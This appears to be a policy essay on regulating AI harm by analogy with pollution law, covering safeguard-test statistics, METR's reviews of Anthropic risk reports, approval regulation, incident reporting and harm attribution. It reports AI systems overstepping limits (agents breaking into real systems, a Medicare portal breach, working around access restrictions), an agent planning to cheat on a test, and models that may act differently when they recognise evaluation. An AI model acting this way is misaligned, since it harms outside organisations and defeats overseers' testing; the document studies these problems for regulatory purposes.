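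Showing that a model is below a threshold is getting harder. Testers can roughly bound a model's abilities when it fails a set of hard tasks, but when it passes most of them, they learn only that the limit is higher. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

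Anthropic's assessments of automated research have had the same problem. In February, the company argued that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Its tests were saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the results to be informative, so the finding about capabilities depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if they answered honestly, a survey of employees is a poor substitute for a direct measurement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

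By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but had found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check this. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors move faster. That is a fair commercial reason, but it means a regulator would need its own access to the evidence.

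### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test sends the model many forbidden requests and counts how often it complies. The test should cover the whole product, including any classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and replies.

The number of requests limits what the test can prove. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is

(1 − p)^n

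To be 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p requests without a failure, because a model that failed at rate p would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through that many. Showing a rate below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 requests without a failure, and showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Even then, the result holds only if the test requests resemble the ones that real users will send.

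If a model's safeguards fail on 1 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 100 different wordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. A useful limit on safeguard failures would therefore need to cover repeated attempts as well as first attempts.

A company can also meet a safeguard limit by making its model refuse almost everything, so the rule needs a second limit, on wrongful refusals. Suppose a model receives a billion requests a day and one in 1,000 is forbidden. A filter that stops 99 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of the others would block 990,000 forbidden requests and about 5 million legitimate ones a day.

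Safeguards can also fail after the test. According to a security blog's account, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Similarly, a factory's scrubber could stop working after the inspector leaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that audit findings state the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when those conditions change, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

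### A low rate and a large total

A failure rate of one in 100,000 requests sounds excellent. At a billion requests a day, it means 10,000 failures daily. The calculation is

F = N × f × p

where F is the number of failures a day, N is the number of requests, f is the share of them that are forbidden and p is how often the model complies with a forbidden request. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden and the model complies with 1 per cent of those, then

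F = 10^9 × 10^−3 × 10^−2 = 10,000

A laboratory measures p but has no influence over N or f, which depend on how many people use the model and what they want from it. If criminals learn that one company's safeguards are slightly weaker than its rivals', f will rise for that company even though its model hasn't changed.

| Requests a day | Failures per request | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
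| 3 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 300,000 | 10,000 |

In the third row, the model fails half as often per request as in the first, but total failures are 50% higher because use has tripled. To keep the total constant, the failure rate would have to fall by the same factor as use grows.

Exhaust limits for cars have the same problem, because they cap emissions per mile but not the number of miles driven. If new cars emit half as much per mile and people drive 2.2 times as far, total emissions rise by 10 per cent even though every car passes its test. Tighter limits can more than offset growth in driving, but regulators have to keep tightening them as driving grows.

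A limit on each company's total harmful outputs would deal with growth in use directly, but it would also punish a developer for being popular and might push users towards a less careful rival that had not yet reached its limit. A limit on the rate of harmful outputs treats large and small developers alike, and a regulator can set it before anyone knows how many customers a model will attract. The regulator could use the rate the best developers already achieve, as in technology-based limits for factories, but would still have to look at the total separately.

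The rate also depends on what the developer counts. Anthropic disclosed this year that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In an evaluation partner's tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. After finding a fourth in transcripts that this search had missed, it scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds, of which 9.2 million showed possible signs of internet access. It found no other incidents as serious.

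The first search gives one incident per 47,000 transcripts. Four incidents among the 9.2 million flagged transcripts is one in 2.3 million, and four among all 481 million is one in 120 million. All three rates are arithmetically correct, but the last would look about 2,500 times better than the first in a report to a regulator. Air law avoids disputes over which figure to use by fixing the averaging time and form of a standard, and a safeguard limit would need to fix which transcripts count in the denominator.

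These incidents also show that a faulty model test can itself harm someone outside the laboratory, whereas a faulty exhaust test of a car on rollers produces a wrong number.

### Volkswagen and the gap between laboratory and road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected when they were being tested. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts this case and applies it to AI. A car on a dynamometer is easy to recognise because its wheels turn in a set pattern while nobody steers. During a test, the software adjusted the engine to reduce emissions, which were substantially higher on the road.

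In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions during real driving. EPA issued a notice of violation in 2015. American law already prohibited such software, which it calls a defeat device, but laboratory tests do not reveal it. After the scandal, regulators moved towards testing cars both in the laboratory and on the road and treating any gap between the results as evidence.

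AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk assessment.

A company can create a similar gap, even if the model behaves no differently in tests, by submitting a different version from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one it released to the public, to LMArena, a public ranking based on head-to-head comparisons. It briefly ranked second, and LMArena then changed its policies. A regulator could prevent this fairly easily by requiring developers to prove that the tested and released models are identical.

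However, differences between testing and use do not always favour the developer. Cybersecurity tests normally run without the released model's safeguards, because the tester wants to know what the model could do if someone removed them. A rule that treated every difference as cheating would discourage this sensible practice. Ferrara's definition avoids this problem by covering only concealed changes in behaviour that respond to signs of a test and make the result look better.

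Ferrara describes two ways to look for such a change. One is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, as regulators now do with cars. Suppose a model complies with 1 in 1,000 forbidden requests in the laboratory and 3 in 1,000 from real users. The model may have recognised the test, or the users may have asked in cleverer ways. The comparison is easier to interpret for cars because two cars on the same road face roughly the same conditions, while two groups of users can send very different requests.

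The other method, a new protocol that Ferrara proposes, keeps the task the same and varies the clues. A tester changes the wording, the technical information attached to the request, who appears to be asking, the overall mix of requests or the signs that someone is watching. If the model's behaviour changes sharply with just one of these, the model is probably responding to that clue. A tester can do this through an ordinary paid API, without seeing the model's internal workings. But Ferrara has not yet tried the protocol, and it would miss a model that responds to a clue outside the five. A model might also learn to recognise the protocol.

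Regulators should probably still require the comparison for common failures, such as giving forbidden instructions, because a popular model would produce enough cases within days. They could let a company release a model to a small share of its customers, compare the results with the laboratory's, and then allow wider release. Replaying real users' requests in the laboratory would also reduce the difference between test requests and real ones. Neither method helps much with a failure that happens once in a billion requests and kills thousands of people, because the comparison would find it only after the harm.

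### What METR could not rule out

The best recent example of an outside check is METR's review of the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. It argued that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment it has not noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any damage.

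In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

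This endorsement is weaker than it first appears. An inspector who finds that a factory pollutes little because its furnace is small has not learned whether its scrubber works, and AI companies release more capable models every few months. In its June test of Mythos 5, METR had already failed to find an upper limit on what that model could do. If reassurance rests mainly on limited capability, each new model weakens it unless the evidence about safeguards and alignment improves at the same time.

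By contrast, when it came to safeguards, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who relied only on the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

METR's review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without separate access to the company's systems. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear without redactions, but an inspector who tests Volkswagen's cars does not need Volkswagen's permission to publish the results.

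*Frontier AI Auditing* grades outside assessments on four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Companies therefore could not currently comply with a law that required them to prove their models were not misaligned, and the regulator would have to either stop every new model or accept less than proof.

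### Approval before release

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the idea of having a government agency decide what follows from a model's test results, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. Under this system, which the paper calls approval regulation, the regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

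A regulator's power to refuse approval makes the tests better, because it gives companies a reason to test more and to test in the way the regulator prefers. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge the next one. AI companies are in a similar position, since customers want the latest model. Most of the cost of approval comes from the tests rather than from the agency's decision.

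Approval suits medicines better than AI models. A molecule stays the same after approval, while a developer can fine-tune a model, or a customer can connect it to new software that changes what it can do. An agency could never finish reviewing every change, but without further review a company could get a harmless version approved and then make it more capable. Regulators also know which harms to check for in a medicine, such as liver damage, but have no similarly complete list for AI. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, to the stress tests that banks underwent before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

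An unapproved medicine on a shelf poses little danger, but an AI model could be dangerous before its release, because someone could steal it and its developer may already be using it for research. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models should need approval before training. There is no model to test before training, so the agency would have to go back to estimates based on computation.

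Approval might still be better than relying on promises to check later. Of the 85 commitments companies made to study new medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, they had fulfilled only 26 five years later. An agency loses much of its influence once the product is on sale. An agency also needs staff. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. They do not regard the obstacles as permanent, and it would help that there are few frontier developers, because an agency could get to know each one.

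### A ban that depends on capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, combines a prohibition with an approval requirement. It would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before advanced systems could be deployed. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report.

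The ban sets no compute limit, unlike the draft treaty, which caps compute at 10^24 FLOP. In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say the ban covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

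A definition based on capability, like a limit on pretraining loss, does not go out of date when algorithms improve. But it also has to distinguish forbidden systems from permitted ones, and the phrase "a broad range" of tasks could already cover models on sale today.

The bill goes further by banning systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate that research and to hack into computers, another listed trait. On that description, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. Reason is a libertarian magazine and would oppose most versions of this bill, but its reading seems right. The sponsors may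 not mind outlawing current models, since they want a pause anyway.

The harder problem is that nobody can test a model before it exists. The bill prohibits developing or possessing a system with a precursor trait, so a company might discover that it had broken the law by running the test that revealed the trait. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, which gives companies some reason to check for risks before they build a model. But the penalties also give a company that already has a model a reason to avoid testing it thoroughly. Requiring companies to test, and protecting those that promptly report a forbidden trait and shut the system down, would reduce the incentive to avoid testing.

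Casar now favours a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might win some Republican support. The bill would need a clearer limit than the word "greatly". Reason reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research accounted for most of the acceleration. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" is a matter of opinion, so a usable limit would have to specify how much acceleration is too much, which tests measure it and over what period.

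## Measuring harm from deployed models and tracing it to developers

Public agencies own air monitors, which stay in one place and measure pollution in a fixed unit whether or not nearby factories cooperate. No comparable instrument exists for AI, so a regulator who wanted an ambient standard would have to rely on incident reports, company records of how people use their products, and surveys of the public.

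| Instrument | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Events that a company noticed and thought worth reporting | Events nobody noticed, and harm spread thinly over many people |
| Company usage data | Signs of trouble in conversations on the company's own service | What happened to the user afterwards, and people who don't use the service |
| Population surveys | Who uses AI, how often and for what | Rare harms, and contact with AI that people don't know about |

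Only the surveys are independent of the companies whose harm the regulator is trying to measure.

### Incident reports

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident. In California and under the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the AI Act, the deadline depends on the incident's severity, according to a CSIS comparison of the rules. Illinois also requires an outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional. An evaluator might find incidents that the company missed or would rather not report.

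These laws should produce better evidence than press releases do, but someone has to decide what counts as an incident. The American laws are written mainly for catastrophes, and most of what went wrong in 2026 was much smaller. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes California's law as a way to generate evidence for later laws. The state still has to work out how to sort the reports it receives and ensure that companies disclose enough about serious incidents. After one of its agents hijacked a German wiki forum, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

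Even the unit for counting harm is uncertain. One entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that one of the models attacked the same company's website in four test runs. A regulator could therefore count one entry, three victims or at least six test runs.

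Incident reports also depend on which developers choose to publish them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it issues with new models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and none from other developers. Anthropic's larger count is much more likely to result from publishing more than from causing more harm.

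A company that looks harder will also find more. If R is the number of reported incidents, I the true number and d the share that somebody detects and reports, then

R = I × d

Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year and reports 10 of them. The next year it improves both its models and its monitoring, so it has 50 incidents and reports 15 of them. Harm has halved, but the number of reports has risen by half, so a ceiling on reported incidents would punish the company for its better monitoring.

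A company and an outside auditor could estimate how many incidents they have both missed by searching the same records separately and comparing their lists. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If the company finds 40 incidents, the auditor finds 30 and 20 are on both lists, the auditor has found half of the company's incidents. It has therefore probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 60. The two searches together found 50, so both missed about ten. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for anyone to spot, which seems likely, but it is better than treating the company's list as complete.

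### What 1.2 million distressed users tell a regulator

Usage data can cover far more people than incident reports. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the result:

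0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people

This is a count of people in distress, and it would be the same if ChatGPT had harmed all of them, helped all of them or made no difference to any of them. People thought about suicide long before chatbots existed, and some people who think about it now tell a chatbot. The harm ChatGPT caused is the difference between what happened to its users and what would have happened to them without it, and nobody can observe the second directly.

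Suppose, for illustration, that 1,200 of the 1.2 million would have attempted suicide in a given week if ChatGPT had not existed. If talking to it raised or lowered the risk by 10 per cent, there would be 120 more or 120 fewer attempts, but OpenAI's estimate would be 1.2 million either way. One family alleges that ChatGPT guided their teenager to take his own life, and the estimate can't be used to work out how many other users were harmed in this way.

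The count itself is also fragile, because the signs are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Imagine that 1.2 million users really are in this kind of distress, and that an automated detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It flags

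960,000 + 799,000 = 1,759,000 people

of whom 45 per cent are false alarms. If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the total drops to about 1.36 million, a fall of 23 per cent, although no user is any better off. Under an ambient standard, a company could appear to have made a large improvement by adjusting its detector.

A weekly figure doesn't translate into an annual one either. The annual total is somewhere between 1.2 million people, if the same people are in distress every week, and 62 million, if they are different people every week. A regulator would need to know where in that range it falls before setting an annual limit.

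OpenAI says that its estimates may change materially as its methods and users change, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. An agency could not enforce an air standard with monitors whose readings might not be comparable over time.

The same data are more useful for judging ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI estimated that its updates had led to a 65 per cent drop in the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines in conversations about self-harm and suicide. This is closer to a measure of emissions than of ambient conditions, because it covers what the model wrote, not what happened to the user. The measure is still imprecise. OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

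### Surveys of exposure

Company data also leave out everyone who isn't a customer. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking using only data from people who buy cigarettes. They propose studying whole populations, covering both people's own use of AI (personal exposure) and the AI that reaches them whether or not they use it (ambient exposure).

Personal exposure is easier to ask about. Parikh and colleagues propose recording whether people have access to AI, which tools they use, how much, for what purpose and how dependent they are on them. Two people who each use a chatbot for an hour a day may have very different exposure if one is writing code and the other has nobody else to talk to.

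Ambient exposure is harder to measure because people often don't know about it. Someone whose insurer uses an algorithm to decide claims can't report that in a survey unless the insurer has told them. Ambient exposure also isn't tied to geography, so one model update can change the exposure of millions of people wherever they live. One person's use can also become another's ambient exposure, because algorithms that learn from a user's behaviour may change what that user's friends see. Researchers studying pollution can compare a polluted town with a clean one, but those studying AI may have no unexposed group for comparison.

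Parikh and colleagues illustrate the framework with a representative survey of 1,163 American adults, 57 per cent of whom use generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults who had not finished high school, 73 per cent rarely or never use AI, compared with 41 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree. Use for health varies by race and ethnicity. About 17 per cent of all adults use AI for health, including 30 per cent of Black adults, 16 per cent of white adults and 9 per cent of Hispanic adults. Some of these groups are small, so the figures are imprecise. But if AI gives bad medical advice, the harm will probably be uneven, and a national average would not show that.

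The survey measures people's exposure to AI but not whether it harms them. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health outcomes.

Adding a few health questions to the survey would help measure common problems but not rare ones. About 660 of the survey's respondents use generative AI. If 0.15 per cent of them resembled the people in OpenAI's estimate, the survey would include about one such person. Finding 100 would require surveying some 117,000 adults, of whom about 67,000 would be AI users.

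A better study would follow the same people over time. Parikh and colleagues outline one that would track teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no diagnosis of depression for 12 months, recording their chatbot use through questionnaires and app logs and counting new cases of depression. Depression-prone teenagers may seek out chatbots, so the researchers would have to adjust for earlier mental health. They would also have to separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of giving up other activities to use it. The chatbot would probably change several times during the study.

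When a company changes its safety filters, researchers can compare people's health before and after, and the comparison would be stronger if the change reached some places earlier than others. But researchers would need to know exactly when the change took place and who received it, and AI companies control that information. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require AI companies to share data, as polluters and drug companies already must. Without that data, an AI regulator would have to estimate harm from surveys alone.

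### Eighty-three days to an email

Air monitors can detect a problem that the polluter hasn't noticed. In the AI incidents of 2026, the victims often learned of the problem late, from the developer.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed an address where the government agency responsible for Medicare takes security tips from the public.

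| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had documented it | up to 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency | at least 29 |
| Total | 83 |

The agency's staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that he called the delay unacceptable and said an inquiry would look at why Australia's own security agencies had not detected the intrusion. He gave the date of the breach as 18 July, a month later than the date in the documents.

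New York's 72-hour deadline would not have prevented most of the delay, which came before OpenAI had any record of the breach. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, 57 days after the breach. A reporting deadline shortens only the time between discovery and disclosure. To shorten the time before discovery, a regulator would have to set requirements for monitoring.

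Anthropic took almost as long to report a smaller incident. On 18 July its model Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News. The police had not known about the incident before then.

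Two cases are too few for an average, but other victims were also unaware. Of the three organisations that Claude models broke into during cybersecurity tests between April and July, two had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, according to the security news site CyberScoop. Anthropic had begun reviewing the transcripts only the week before it announced the incidents. OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That is faster than in the other cases, but still far too slow to stop an agent that is attacking a hospital.

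An 80-day delay would matter less for particulates than for AI models, because EPA judges an area on three years of readings. AI companies release new models every few months, so a regulator could receive the first report about a model just as its successor comes out.

### Harm before a model reaches the public

None of these incidents came from a member of the public using a product. The Medicare agent was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Claude sent the false tip during a test. An ambient standard that counted only harm from released products would not have covered either case, nor would a safeguard limit that applied only to the version on sale.

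Government testing can cause harm too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice, and the safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute has since changed the practice. A regulator that required more such tests without better isolation could increase the harm it was trying to measure.

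In October, Anthropic disclosed other unintended actions from its evaluations and internal use. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal. The company did not name the affected organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, outside researchers can't check whether the impact was minimal.

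Internal use is likely to make up a larger share of total use as companies give more of their own work to agents. A regulator would therefore have to count harm from every running model, including those not released to customers.

### Working out who caused it

Once a regulator has a total for the harm, it has to work out how much came from each source. This was easy in the Medicare case because OpenAI admitted responsibility, but it is much harder when nobody does.

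The harm from several AI systems often isn't the sum of what each contributes, as it is in the simple model of air pollution in a town. Suppose a fraudster steals $1 million by using one company's model to find victims, a second company's to write to them and a third company's to imitate a relative's voice. If the fraud needed all three models, each caused the whole loss, and the three shares add up to $3 million. If any one of the three would have been enough, removing a single model would have changed nothing, so each share is zero. A regulator would have to choose a rule for dividing the $1 million, and no measurement could show that the rule was correct.

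Fraud also involves a person's choice, unlike pollution from a smokestack. How much of the $1 million is attributable to a developer depends on whether the fraudster would have committed the fraud anyway, with a search engine and a telephone. AI may save a skilled criminal a few hours or make the crime possible for an unskilled one, but the bank's loss is the same in both cases.

Harm is harder to trace when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run and alter the model on their own computers, and the developer has no record of what they do. Companies that keep their models on their own servers have logs that could prove their involvement. A system that relied on logs would therefore attribute more harm to those companies and less to developers of open-weight models.

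Measuring harm by model family can also hide differences between versions. CyberScoop reports that the Claude models in Anthropic's tests behaved differently when they encountered signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 identified the systems as live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also noticed the signs but dismissed them, treating a system date of 2026 as proof that it was still in a simulation. The newest of the three, an unreleased model, stopped. A yearly total for Claude would combine the model that kept attacking with the one that stopped.

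Responsibility for those incidents is also divided between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic attributed the internet connection to a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The partner might reply that Anthropic's models carried out the attacks. The newest model's behaviour gives this reply some support, because it shows that a model connected by mistake can still stop.

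*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sets out the information an investigator would need to trace an incident of this kind, including which tools the agent used, such as a browser or a command line, what reasoning it wrote down and how the developer built it. The written reasoning can be very informative. For example, one OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat on a test by skipping part of it. An investigator with such records could probably explain a single break-in, but it would be impractical to do the same for a million small frauds, most of which never produce a complaint that mentions AI.

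### Charging every developer for the total

Economists faced a similar problem with farms. Fertiliser and pesticides wash off many fields into one river, and an inspector can test the river but can't tell whose field the chemicals came from. Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed a charge that doesn't require anyone to find out. Each farm pays according to the pollution in the river, whoever caused it. Segerson's 1985 working paper of the same title gives the formula. Farm i pays

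Tᵢ = tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ when x is above x̄

Tᵢ = tᵢ(x − x̄) when x is at or below x̄

where x is the measured pollution, x̄ is the target, tᵢ is a rate per unit and kᵢ is a fixed penalty for missing the target. If the river is cleaner than the target, the first term is negative and the farm receives money.

Each farm pays for the whole excess rather than a share of it. To see why, suppose two AI developers, A and B, have models that contribute to fraud. Annual losses are $130 million and the target is $100 million. Preventing *a* million dollars of fraud costs A a total of *a*²/40 million dollars, and preventing *b* million costs B *b*²/20 million. Prevention is cheap at first and gets more expensive as a developer does more of it. The fixed penalty is zero, and the rate is $1 for each dollar of fraud above the target.

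Developer A then gains by preventing more fraud as long as preventing another dollar of it costs less than a dollar. This holds until a = 20, and for B until b = 10. Fraud falls by $30 million to the target, so neither company pays a charge. Developer A spends $10 million on safeguards and B spends $5 million.

If the regulator instead splits the excess equally, each company saves only 50 cents for every dollar of fraud it prevents. Each stops halfway, and fraud falls only to $115 million.

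| Case ($ million) | A prevents | B prevents | Fraud | Each company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 0 | 130 | 0 |
| Each pays half the excess | 10 | 5 | 115 | 7.5 |
| Each pays the whole excess | 20 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole excess, but B does nothing | 20 | 0 | 110 | 10 |
| Whole excess, and criminals add 30 | 20 | 10 | 130 | 30 |

The scheme spares the regulator from working out which model helped which fraudster, and lets each company choose the safeguards that suit it. When harm is measured in dollars and every dollar counts the same, the right rate is one dollar per dollar of harm, so the regulator doesn't need to know what prevention costs either. The target affects how much the companies pay but not how hard they try to prevent harm. Segerson accepts that in other cases, setting the rates would require estimates of costs, damage and each polluter's effect on the total.

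Companies would object to the outcomes in the last two rows. In one, A does everything right and still pays $10 million because B did nothing. In the other, both companies do everything right and pay $30 million each because crime went up. Segerson acknowledges that a polluter may have to pay for influences outside its control and can't be sure what the bill will be. A company that doesn't mind risk, as the model assumes, may tolerate that uncertainty, but a start-up could go bankrupt over somebody else's fraud. The total bill also grows with the number of companies. With ten developers, an excess of $30 million would mean $300 million in payments. Karp, another economist, traces the idea to earlier work on teams whose members can't be judged individually, and examines the concern that the tax burden may be excessive.

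The payments can also lead to too much prevention. Each dollar of fraud prevented saves A and B two dollars between them, so if they cooperate, they would prevent $60 million of fraud, bring losses down to $70 million and collect $30 million each from the government. Preventing the last $30 million of that fraud would cost them $45 million, which would be a waste of money for everyone except the two companies. A handful of frontier developers wouldn't struggle to organise this, as farmers along a river might. Segerson's fixed penalty can reduce the problem, because a regulator that relies more on the penalty can pay out less when pollution is low.

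Two other weaknesses are more serious for AI. A regulator can charge only the developers it can reach, and much of the harm may come from open-weight models whose developers are abroad. Domestic companies would then pay for harm they could not reduce, and some of their customers might move to the exempt models.

The scheme also needs a measurement that the polluters don't control. Segerson's inspector takes a sample from the river, so a farmer can't lower the result by withholding information. For most AI harm, the regulator would depend on incident reports and usage data from the companies that pay the charge. A developer that found $5 million of unreported fraud in its logs would save itself and every other developer $5 million each by not reporting it. Banks could provide much of the count for fraud, but if an agent breaks into a portal unnoticed, the developer may be the only one who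 ever knows.

Economists who study diffuse pollution have kept looking for alternatives. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) includes random fines, contracts, input taxes and input limits in its list. Input limits are there because an inspector who can't trace the runoff from a field can still count the bags of fertiliser going onto it. Compute thresholds appeal to AI regulators for the same reason.

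## Choosing an acceptable level of harm from AI

A charge like Segerson's needs a target level of harm. Even if a regulator knew exactly how much money people lost to AI-assisted fraud each year, someone would still have to decide how much was too much. When EPA makes that kind of decision, it has a fixed unit and several decades of earlier limits to start from, but an AI regulator would have neither.

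### What a standard would have to specify

A standard for harm from AI would have to specify the harm, the period, the population and the acceptable level. The table shows two draft standards, one for a frequent harm and one for a catastrophe, with invented levels.

| Part | AI-assisted fraud | Mass-casualty event |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Money lost to frauds in which the criminal used an AI model | A single event that kills 1,000 or more people and would not have happened without the model |
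| Period | A year, averaged over three years | Each year the model is running, inside or outside the company |
| Among whom | Adults in the country | Anyone in the world |
| Level | $10 per adult | A probability of 1 in 10,000 per model |
| Evidence | Surveys of victims and bank records | Estimates of how such an event could happen |

The fraud standard would work much like an air standard. Suppose 1 adult in 200 loses money to this kind of fraud each year and the average victim loses $2,000, which comes to $10 per adult. A survey of 100,000 adults would find about 500 victims, enough to distinguish a loss of $10 per adult from one of $15. Victims often won't know whether the criminal used AI, so bank investigators would have to estimate the share of losses that involved it.

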